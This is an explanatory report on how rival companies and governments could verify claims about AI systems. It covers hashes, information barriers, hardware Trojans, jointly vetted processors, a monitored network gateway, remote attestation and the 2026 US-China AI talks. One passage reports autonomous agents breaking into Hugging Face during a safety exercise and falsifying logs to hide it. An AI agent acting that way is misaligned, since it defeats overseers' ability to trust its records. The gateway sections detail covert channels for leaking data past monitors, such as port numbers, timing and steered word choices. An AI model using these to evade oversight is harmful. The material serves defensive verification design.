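# Trust in AI verification between organisations and countries that share no institutions

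## What it means to accept another party's verification result

AI verification means checking a claim about an artificial intelligence system or how it was developed. The claim may be about the data and computing power used to develop a model, its score on a safety test, or the number of specialised chips a government owns. Within one country, these checks rely on institutions that both sides already obey. A court can punish a false statement, a regulator can send inspectors, and an accreditation body can confirm that a testing laboratory is competent. Companies in different countries share few of these institutions and rival governments share almost none, so they need other grounds for believing each other's results.

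### From claim to action

The *prover* is the party whose AI system or conduct is being checked (arms controllers call it the host). The *verifier* is the person, body or device that does the checking. The *relying party* decides whether to accept the result. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a government that sends its own inspectors into a rival's data centre is both verifier and relying party. A ministry that reads a report by an evaluator the developer hired is only a relying party. It has never seen the model, so it has to judge the evaluator as well as the developer.

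The process that leads from a claim to a decision can fail at several points. The prover makes a claim, for example that a new model cannot give useful help with a cyberattack, and supplies evidence such as test transcripts, access to the model or records from its machines. The verifier uses this evidence to produce a *verification result*, which is a stated finding on a specific claim, together with the evidence and method behind it. The finding must be specific enough that an observation could refute it. "With its safeguards switched off, the model completed 3 of 40 intrusion tasks on 1 June" meets this standard, but "The model is safe" is too vague. The relying party accepts or rejects the finding and then acts, for example by granting a licence, lifting a restriction or holding back a programme of its own.

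Accepting a result is different from acting on it. A government may believe a result and do nothing about it, or publicly endorse a result that its own experts doubt because it wants to preserve an agreement. Officials' public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they believe.

### The technical vocabulary

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. A data centre is a building that houses them, often tens of thousands together, with the power and cooling they need. In a training run, developers pass data through a model on those chips for weeks or months while a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The finished weights are computer files, and companies guard them because anyone who copies them has the model. A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such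 as the ability to help a novice make a poison.

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform 4 × 10^18 a second together, and reach 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. An inspector can therefore check a claim about the size of a run partly by counting chips and hours.

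A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and changing one number among the billions in a model produces a completely different string. A prover can publish the hash of its weights while keeping the weights secret. If it later swaps in another model, the hash will no longer match. To cheat, it would need two models with the same hash, and finding them takes about 2^128 attempts by the best general method. At a billion billion attempts a second, this would take about ten trillion years.

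To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature against the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the contents are true, and the relying party still has to find out from another source whose key it is.

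### Where the trust goes

Trusting a party's intentions means believing that it will not try to deceive, while trusting its competence means believing that it can do the job and will notice its own mistakes. A party often deserves one kind of trust but not the other. For example, a hostile government may run an excellent laboratory.

AI makes it harder to accept another party's verification result because the system being checked can itself corrupt the evidence. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out online tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company in that position could hand over its logs in good faith and still mislead an inspector.

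Trust in a procedure is the belief that its steps would expose a false claim even if some of the people carrying them out were dishonest or careless. Political parties that distrust each other accept an election count because each has observers at the counting tables. They trust the procedure rather than their opponents, so they also rely on things the observers cannot see, such as the accuracy of the voters' roll.

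Verification moves trust from one object to others. Suppose a developer claims to sell the same model that an outside laboratory tested in March. Without a check, a customer has only the developer's word. If the laboratory recorded a hash of the weights in March and an inspector computes a matching hash today, the customer no longer has to take the developer's word on this point. The customer relies instead on the mathematics of the hash function, the laboratory's record, the inspector, and the computer from which the inspector read the file, which might be using a different file to serve users. Every such chain ends in a *root of trust*, a component or organisation that the relying party must trust before any other link counts.

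Trusting a verification procedure is often better than trusting a company. Cryptographers have publicly tried to break SHA-256 for more than twenty years, and nobody can test a company's intentions that way. But a head of government cannot read a cryptographic proof, so they will have to trust their own experts' assessment of it.

Optimists think engineering can shift trust onto objects so open to inspection that suspicion between the parties stops mattering. If so, better instruments should make possible agreements that suspicion alone had blocked. Sceptics answer that governments accept results for political reasons, and that a technical finding gives them at most a justification. On this view, the instruments will go unused until leaders want an agreement for other reasons, and leaders who do want one may settle for fairly crude instruments.

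### Declared and undeclared activity

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a prover's declaration and its completeness. A verifier tests correctness by visiting declared sites and comparing what it finds with the declaration. To test completeness, it has to search for undeclared activity without knowing where it is or whether it exists, and no number of successful visits to declared sites can rule such activity out. Iraq kept its declared nuclear sites under international inspection in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors uncovered the extent of that programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

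The gap is wide for AI because a small share of a large stock of chips is enough for a large training run. Suppose, for illustration, that a state declares five million AI chips and inspectors confirm what each one has been doing. If the inspectors' estimate of the state's total stock could be wrong by 2 per cent, another 100,000 chips may exist elsewhere. At the speed given earlier, and if they worked together equally well, those chips would finish a 10^25-operation training run in about three days.

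A state can also use chips located in other countries. The US Commerce Department has restricted access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, because Chinese organisations could rent computing capacity there without buying the restricted hardware, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be ...*. A count of the chips inside China would miss this use. An agreement on training runs would have to include the third countries that host such data centres, or its coverage would be incomplete.

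### Three recurring cases

A company may refuse to show anyone its model's weights, while an outside tester, perhaps a foreign government's safety institute, refuses to show the company its test questions. The tester keeps them secret because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass them, and because some may be too hazardous to publish. Double-blind evaluation methods aim to run the test without revealing the weights or the questions. Each side can still cheat. The company might substitute a better-behaved model during the test, and the tester might misreport the score.

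If both parties were in one country, a contract and a court might be enough. Across a border, neither can count on a court that would make the other pay, or on an accreditor whose opinion of the tester both respect. No police force can search both premises. They probably share a supplier, because a handful of firms design most of the world's advanced AI chips. That gives them a common object to trust, but it makes them depend heavily on one manufacturer. If the relying party accepts a false result, a model with a dangerous ability reaches the public with a clean test record. If the company also publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. A leak of the test questions does less harm at first, but it makes every later score on them suspect.

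A body in one country examines an AI system, for instance one that reads medical scans, and certifies that it meets stated requirements. The developer wants to sell the system in a second country, where the regulator must decide whether to accept the certificate or require a new assessment. Testing, inspection and certification of this kind are called *conformity assessment*. Each country has its own courts, police and accreditors, but they share none, so the second country's regulator cannot enter the certifier's offices, compel its records or withdraw its licence. Governments can address this with a *mutual recognition* arrangement, under which each accepts results from the other's assessment bodies. The European Union attaches its own conditions to such recognition. Wrongly accepting a certificate harms patients or customers in the second country, while only authorities abroad can discipline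 the certifier. The regulator can usually reverse a mistaken acceptance by ordering the product off the market.

Two rival governments agree to declare all training runs above some size, and each must believe that the other has declared every one. Each is therefore both prover and relying party. No court can compel either government, and neither would accept an accreditor or a police force from the other side. Even a common chip supplier is becoming doubtful. TechRadar quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced chip from the American firm Nvidia that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, as Chinese firms develop their own.

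A state that accepts a rival's false assurance may hold back while the rival secretly trains a stronger system, and it may find out too late to catch up. Wrongly accusing an honest rival is harmful too, since it can destroy the agreement and restart the race the accusing government wanted to avoid. Completeness matters most in this case because the state needs to know whether its rival has undisclosed systems, whereas in the secret test and the foreign certificate, the relying party already knows which system it is asking about.

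### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have been in contact about AI since at least 2024. That year they agreed on the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the defence affairs site War on the Rocks (2026). They returned to AI in 2026 but published no means of checking each other. In September, officials held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, the governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round of talks in November, Xinhua reported in *Urgent*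 (2026). The White House announced much the same, using President Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

Neither step has a verification or enforcement mechanism. War on the Rocks classed both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. The precedents are mixed. Washington used its 1963 hotline to Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. But Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement, in 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A hotline does not oblige either side to believe the other, and for many purposes it can work without any agreed method of checking.

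By November the talks had made little public progress. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed discussions at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange might make test results easier to compare later, but it would not commit either government to accept the other's results.

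Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported this alongside Xinhua's version, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so the public evidence for its military terms is Bessent's interview.

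The Shenzhen understanding is still too vague to verify. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation once, and the US government has not answered. TechRadar found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Until the two governments agree on what counts as human involvement, even an inspector with full access to both armies would not know what to look for.

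It is unclear whether the dialogue session due by November took place. A single report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November, and news searches found no account of the session being held or cancelled. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

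The incident channel also has gaps. The Straits Times quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Each government would therefore have to be a relying party for its own companies' reports before it could be a credible prover to the other government.

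The hardest case for the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into sensitive infrastructure in the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted in The Straits Times, found it unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The government receiving that assurance would have to judge a claim about intentions, perhaps within hours, and the most obvious evidence would be logs from the country the agent came from.

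## Equipment that both sides can trust

A government that receives logs from a rival's computers needs to know whether they are accurate, and the same goes for data from any instrument used in verification, from a radiation detector to a chip that counts another chip's calculations. The verifier needs *equipment authentication*, the assurance that an instrument reports accurately, while the prover needs *equipment certification*, the assurance that it is safe to use and leaks no secrets. Certification in this sense is unrelated to the certificates of conformity that regulators accept for products. Usage varies. The UK government, for example, has defined equipment authentication more broadly, requiring both inspectors and hosts to approve the equipment as meeting an agreed specification and unable to acquire sensitive information.

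### Who was last alone with the device

The host needs assurance that a device will not leak secrets, and the inspectors need assurance that its readings are genuine. These conflict because each side gets its assurance by examining the device in private, and anyone who can do that can also alter it. Suppose inspectors build a radiation detector at home and ship it to a foreign weapons plant. The host will want to take it apart first, in case it contains a hidden memory or a radio transmitter. When the host hands it back, the inspectors cannot tell whether it now shows "pass" every time. If the host builds the detector instead, the inspectors have the same doubt from the start. They could take it home to check it, but then the host would not let it near a secret again. After a measurement the device may also hold classified data, so the host may refuse to let it leave the building.

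If a computer held both a company's weights and a foreign tester's secret questions, the company would want to search it for anything that could copy the weights, and the tester would want proof that nobody had touched it since the tester last checked it.

Testing a detector on known samples helps only a little. Even if it correctly shows "pass" for plutonium and "fail" for lead, someone who wanted to cheat could have added a hidden switch that changes its behaviour during the real measurement, so the parties also need some assurance about what is inside.

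### Information barriers

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from nuclear weapons while its shape and composition were still secret, which ruled out the agency's ordinary measurements. Their solution was an *information barrier*, a combination of hardware and procedure that lets an instrument measure a secret object but releases only an agreed answer. The instrument would check a few attributes, such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium and whether it held more than a set amount, and show the results as coloured lights. In an open mode, used with unclassified test sources, it would display its full readings so that inspectors could check its accuracy. The initiative ended before either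 country had placed classified material under the scheme.

In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to work together on verifying the dismantlement of warheads, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). They agreed on one design for the measuring equipment, and each country built a prototype. A germanium detector recorded the energies of gamma rays coming from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compared them with those of the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant there was too little of it or none. The unit then deleted the data.

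The inspectors saw only a coloured light, so they had to know how the device worked to trust its result. Designing it jointly gave both sides that knowledge. The engineers used standard commercial components and laid them out so that an inspector could easily spot an unauthorised change. They also made the unit modular, so that before a measurement the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, then take the removed one away and examine it thoroughly. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

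In June 2009 Britain and Norway tested both prototype information barriers in a mock dismantlement in Norway. They swapped roles to avoid exposing real secrets, with Norway playing a nuclear power called Torland and Britain sending the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's nuclear core. Both prototypes worked. But the host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, its staff took every measurement under the inspectors' supervision, and the inspectors did not authenticate the equipment. The exercise showed that people could use an information barrier during an inspection, but not whether a suspicious inspector would have trusted the result its lights displayed.

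A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went less smoothly. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that security rules prevented the British hosts from describing how the weapon container was built or sharing plans of the building. The Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the hosts might alter the detector's readings from outside, for example by placing something near it, and they failed to develop a suitable inspection strategy. Even a trustworthy detector is of limited use if the inspectors know too little about the room it stands in. The two governments concluded that equipment needs protection at every stage, from delivery to retrieval.

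By then the engineers had moved on from cobalt to plutonium. The improved device checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. They tried it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, present. After corrections, they tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. In 2015 the two governments could claim that it recognised weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a larger group of states with and without nuclear weapons, lists information barriers among the "potentially applicable" technologies in its *Phase I Summary Report*, but concedes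 that tough challenges remain.

The UK-Norway device owed much of its credibility to its simplicity, which is hard to reproduce for AI. An electronic unit that sorts gamma rays by energy can use parts that an inspector understands. An information barrier for a secret AI test would have to run the model itself and release only the score, and running a large model takes advanced processors, each with tens of billions of transistors.

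### Random selection

Random selection avoids the problem of private access by giving up some of the equipment. The prover supplies a batch of identical devices, and the verifier picks some at random, takes them away and dismantles them. The verifier never returns these devices, so the prover need not worry about what was done to them. The prover cannot know in advance which devices the verifier will pick, so altering any of them risks detection.

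Suppose the prover supplies 20 devices and the verifier picks 5 at random to dismantle. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 possible selections. If the prover has altered 10 devices, C(10,5) = 252 of those selections contain no altered device, so the chance of missing them all is 252/15,504, or about 1.6 per cent. If the prover has altered only 2, C(18,5) = 8,568 selections contain neither, and the chance of missing both is about 55 per cent.

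Random selection is good at detecting widespread tampering but can easily miss tampering limited to a few devices. If two of the 20 devices were altered, the verifier would have to dismantle 16, chosen at random, to bring the chance of missing both below 5 per cent.

How much this matters depends on how the parties use the 15 remaining devices. If they pick one at random for a single measurement, a prover with two altered devices has only about a 7 per cent chance of escaping detection and getting an altered one into use (55 per cent multiplied by 2/15). But if they use all 15 at once, each monitoring a different cable out of a data centre, one altered device might be enough, and the prover's chance of success would then be the full 55 per cent.

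The calculation also assumes that an examiner who dismantles an altered device will recognise the alteration, which is harder when the alteration is inside a chip. Comparing the devices with one another or with the drawings would not expose a flaw in the common design, because all 20 devices would have it. Joint design is meant to deal with such flaws.

### Hardware Trojans

A *hardware Trojan* is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuits. It might leak a cryptographic key or disable a security check, and it can stay inactive until it receives a particular signal, so ordinary testing may never trigger it. A software update can't remove it. Most companies that design chips send the plans to an outside factory (a foundry), and someone could alter the plans on the way or at the factory.

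*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, describes a test of how well inspectors could find such changes by comparing chips with their plans. The researchers stripped down four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and made several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers. They could not plant Trojans in finished chips, so a colleague altered the plans for the analysts, who searched for mismatches without knowing what or where they were. The analysts found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which engineers assemble a chip.

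The overall detection rate of 92.5 per cent is misleading, because all three misses occurred on the 28-nanometre chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results for the 24 changes that swapped one standard cell for another, six on each chip. The original team found only three of the six swaps on the 28-nanometre chip. With so few trials, the true detection rate for such swaps on that chip could be between about 12 and 88 per cent.

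Dorschel and colleagues developed a better method, which compares the positions of the vertical connections in each cell. It found all 24 swaps but raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. The test was easier than the first, because the altered plans were already public and several of the researchers had worked on the original study.

More troublingly, Dorschel and colleagues found that some cells with different functions look alike. In the 28-nanometre cell library, some buffers, which pass a bit on unchanged, had exactly the same pattern of connections as some inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. They found five pairs of matching cells with different functions in that library and one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. Sharper images of the same kind would not tell them apart. The researchers then showed, in a design they did not manufacture, that swapping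 two of these cells would make a small open-source processor treat every program as fully privileged.

More elaborate microscopy can reveal differences in the silicon's chemical treatment, which might distinguish some of these cells, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive. It is much cheaper to design the chip without the cell types that cause the problem. When the researchers barred these nine types from the 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013 per cent and its timing worsened by 0.047 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

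However, this remedy requires the verifier to have a say in the design before manufacture. The study assumed an honest designer and an attacker who could only swap standard cells. A wholly dishonest foundry could do much more. Today's leading AI chips have far finer features than 28 nanometres, and the researchers expect lookalike cells to be more common at smaller sizes. Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample, and the odds from the 20-device example apply again.

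*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys countermeasures from chip design through to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral third parties. Rivals may find the last recommendation the hardest to follow because they share no neutral body that could do the verification.

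### Jointly vetted processors

One response to the Trojan problem is to concentrate the vetting on one small component. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses FlexHEG, a proposed technology in which each AI device contains a *guarantee processor* that makes verifiable claims about the AI chip's past and future behaviour. The processor might report, for example, that the chip had taken part in no training run above an agreed size, or guarantee that the chip would not join such a run until both governments had authorised it. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the AI chip from the device's owner. As with any signed evidence, the relying party would also have to know who vouches for the processor's signing key.

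Two rivals could vet such a processor much as Britain and Norway vetted their detector, by reviewing the design together, watching its production and dismantling a random sample. Sampling works better here than for a handful of gateways, because a state would need many corrupt processors to hide a large training run. Suppose it has 100,000 AI chips and needs 10,000 for the secret run. An inspector who examines 50 guarantee processors at random has only about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 50) of missing every altered one, provided that the examination can recognise an alteration. But sampling will not help if someone has hidden a flaw in the common design or software, because all 100,000 processors will have it.

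In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are sceptical of verification that relies on the AI chips themselves. Making a chip's built-in features more secure may require the manufacturer to delay, redesign or replace the whole product, which goes against its commercial interests. They expect such mechanisms to have irreparable design flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, perhaps replacing millions of insecure chips. Intel's SGX, a 2015 technology for protecting data during processing, is a discouraging precedent because researchers have found many vulnerabilities in it.

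A separate guarantee processor addresses part of this objection, because engineers can design it solely for security. But every AI device, including those already in use, would still need one, and both sides would have to trust the same chip. Baker and colleagues prefer to consider verification hardware that is separate from the AI chips, so that engineers can specialise each for its purpose.

### Chips from suppliers unlikely to collude

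Another approach accepts that some chips are corrupt and limits the harm any one of them can do. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) built Myst, a device based on this principle that creates cryptographic keys and uses them to decrypt and sign data. Myst divides each private key among chips from different suppliers. The key stays secret as long as at least one chip is not corrupt. Even if all the chips are corrupt, it stays secret unless they all collude.

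To create a key, each chip draws a random secret number, x_i, and computes a public value, Y_i = x_i·G, where G is an agreed point on an elliptic curve. Recovering x_i from Y_i is practically impossible. Each chip first sends the others a hash of its public value and reveals the value itself only after it has received everyone else's hash. This prevents a corrupt chip from basing its value on the others' to steer the result. The sum of the public values becomes the group's public key. No chip ever holds the matching private key, which is the sum of the secret numbers.

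If each supplier has an independent probability p of delivering a corrupt chip, a group of k chips is secure with probability 1 − p^k. At p = 10 per cent, a group of three chips is secure with probability 99.9 per cent. Adding chips raises the cost of the device in proportion to k and reduces the chance of failure exponentially. Mavroudis and colleagues' prototype had 120 tamper-resistant chips on one board, and its computing overhead for decryption and signing was below 1 per cent.

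The formula depends heavily on the suppliers being independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one actor controls all the suppliers, the risk of failure cannot fall below 1 per cent, however many chips the operator adds. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, rates the severity of the threat when several adversaries cooperate to insert a Trojan.

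Hostility between rival governments makes them less likely to collude, so they could share a signing device without needing a neutral manufacturer. If the device split its key between American and Chinese chips, the key could stay secret from both governments even if each had compromised every chip from its own country, because neither would want to give its share to the other.

The method protects only a key and the operations that use it. Mavroudis and colleagues assume that the operator sets the device up properly and chooses a diverse group of chips, and that the software is not malicious. Rivals would need to share those jobs. A compromised computer with permission to use the device could also obtain a valid signature on a false statement.

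### A network tap with no shared processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) describes a design meant to avoid having any processor that both sides must trust. It records hashes of the information entering and leaving an AI data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes and can later challenge the prover to produce the data behind any of them. The prover sends that data to a separate, secured facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that the result matches, without showing the data to the verifier. This is meant to stop a prover from running a secret job and sending the results out through the monitored cables.

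The hashes come from a gateway on the cables between the AI chips and the outside world. It sits just inside the point where the data centre encrypts and decrypts its traffic, so that the content is still readable. Data travels through it in packets, which are small chunks that each have a header with the address and other delivery details.

Hashing alone would not prevent hidden messages, because a sender can choose some header fields freely. For example, a computer picks a port number when it opens a connection, and it could pick 5000 to signal 0 and 5001 to signal 1. At 1,000 connections a second, this method alone would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway therefore contains a *warden*, a processor that overwrites the free fields, sets padding to zero and keeps tables so that replies still reach the right computer. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule,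 because the gaps between them could also encode messages.

Some of the new values have to be random, because outsiders could hijack connections whose numbers they could predict. If either party chose these values alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides use a coin-flip protocol, which works like key creation in Myst. Each side's number generator commits to a string of bits, and neither reveals its string until both have committed. The gateway then combines the strings, putting a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the prover's string is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one string is truly random, the other side cannot control the result. The generators prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets do not have to wait.

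A hash processor then computes a fingerprint of the content of each group of packets and sends it to the verifier along a dedicated optical fibre. The prover will worry that this processor might hide the prover's secrets among the hashes, so a passive optical splitter, which needs no power and runs no software, divides the light between two outgoing fibres. One goes to the verifier and the other to the prover, which can recompute every hash from its own copy of the data and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the prover from using its branch to interfere with the verifier's.

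The hash processor might still signal through the timing of its messages, so the prover controls a second device that spaces them evenly. The verifier has a splitter after that device to check that it has not changed the hashes. Each part therefore has either an owner who relies on it or an outside check:

| Part | What the prover can check | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number generators, one from each side | The other side's revealed string matches its commitment | The same |
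| Warden | Outgoing header fields match the joint random numbers | The same |
| Hash processor | Every hash matches the prover's own calculation, and nothing else leaves | The verifier relies on this part |
| Timing device for the hashes | The prover relies on this part | The hashes are the same before and after it |

The prover also needs protection against guessing. A hash cannot be reversed, but someone can guess the input and check whether its hash matches. If each hash covered a single word fragment from a chatbot's answer, the verifier could try all 200,000 or so fragments in the model's vocabulary almost instantly. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess about seven consecutive fragments of ordinary text in a month. They suggest hashing longer stretches, such as 100 packets at a time.

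The design removes the need for a jointly trusted processor but has several other requirements, the largest being that the gateway must be the only route for data out of the building. The design leaves the physical monitoring this requires to others, along with leaks by radio, power line or heat. The verifier also relies on a hash processor installed on the prover's premises, so it has to make sure that nobody opens or replaces it. If the prover secretly substituted a processor that hashed invented traffic, and kept records to match, later challenges might not detect the substitution. It therefore still matters who was last alone with the device, though the device is much simpler than an AI chip. The gateway can use reprogrammable chips, which are harder to sabotage at the factory because an attacker there does not know what circuit the buyer will load.

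The prover must also store everything it may later have to show the verifier. For 100,000 AI chips answering users at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate an upper limit of about 1,260 petabytes of storage a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The verifier can check a small sample of these records. If the prover has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record.

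The most serious known weakness is in the model's own answers. A model often chooses among several plausible words, and a prover could steer those choices to carry a hidden message. Re-running the work exposes most of this steering, but small differences in how chips round numbers still leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per word fragment. A data centre with 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 fragments a second, could leak 40 million bits a second. At that rate, the prover could smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in chatbot replies in under three days. This worst case assumes full use of the data centre and complete control of its output. Closing the gap depends on making the computation exactly repeatable. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, would carry only about a thousand bits a day.

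The tap's position creates other limits. It does not prevent a secret computation inside the building, and a short answer, such as the result of a military simulation, could escape through a very low-bandwidth channel. It also does not restrict hidden messages coming in, and it cannot reveal an undeclared data centre.

Cankaya and colleagues call the proposal conceptual and say it still needs empirical validation. They report that a Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit cable, which is common at the edge of a data centre. Several of the components are more established. The German stock exchange uses dozens of commercial network taps to timestamp trades, and engineers elsewhere have built wardens that work at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues recommend a small demonstration with one AI server, one gateway and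 one verification server, which they expect to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

Britain and Norway, which are military allies, began designing an information barrier in 2007, and eight years later it worked only in the laboratory. Winning a rival's confidence in such a device would probably take much longer.

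## Signed evidence from secure enclaves, and who vouches for the signature

A relying party often cannot examine the computer that produced a result, which may be in another country, in a building closed to foreign inspectors. *Remote attestation* is a substitute for inspection in which the computer's hardware digitally signs a report stating which software the computer is running. Such reports usually come from a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor that also keeps data encrypted while in use.

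Engineers developed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider they do not fully trust. The provider could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. With an enclave, the provider could still cheat in either way, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals*, but only with help from the chip's manufacturer. A customer who thinks the two companies are unlikely to collude therefore has good reason to trust the machine.

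### How a chip reports its software

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or someone steals the keys the manufacturer uses to sign certificates, every later step in the process is unreliable.

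When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A technician who read the memory directly would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

The software loads in layers: the firmware starts the operating system, which starts the application. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, a step that engineers call measurement. A common way to store these hashes is in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. If L_i is the i-th layer, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, the register's value after that layer is

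m_i = H(m_(i−1) ‖ H(L_i)).

The final value depends on every layer and on their order. Suppose an operator alters the operating system so that it copies data to an outside address. The firmware hashes the altered system before starting it, so the evidence is already in the register when the system starts.

To check the machine, the relying party sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs a report containing the nonce, the measurements and the public half of a key pair that the enclave created when it started. The relying party checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the values it expects.

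The nonce stops an operator from reusing an old report after changing the software. The new public key protects against an operator who forwards a genuine report from a clean enclave but sends the relying party's data to another machine. The relying party ties its encrypted connection to that key, so the other machine cannot read the data.

If all these checks succeed, the relying party knows that a genuine chip has loaded software with a particular fingerprint. It still needs to know what that software does.

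### From a fingerprint to known source code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the binary file that a processor runs. The attestation report contains a hash of that file. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time or the names of folders. The hashes then differ completely, and someone who has read the source code cannot tell whether the mismatch comes from such harmless details or from a change to the code.

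A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so that everyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, bit for bit. The relying party can read the code, compile it on its own computer and compare the resulting hash with the one in the report. Two rival governments could each do this without taking the other's word for anything. If many people rebuild the software, one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

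Outsiders cannot rebuild all of the software, because manufacturers keep the lowest-level code in their processors secret. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, because the relying party already trusts the manufacturer to sign the report. The code is also the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one of them. These arguments should reassure someone who distrusts the operator, but not a government that distrusts the manufacturer.

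Reading the source code can also be a huge task. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined a typical collection of 48 open-source AI projects and found that it drew in 11,508 software packages with about 392 million lines of code. At 1,000 lines an hour, one auditor would need almost 200 working years to read them. A single safety test needs only part of this software, since the collection also covers data gathering and training. Even so, the count shows why verifiers would prefer a short program written for the purpose.

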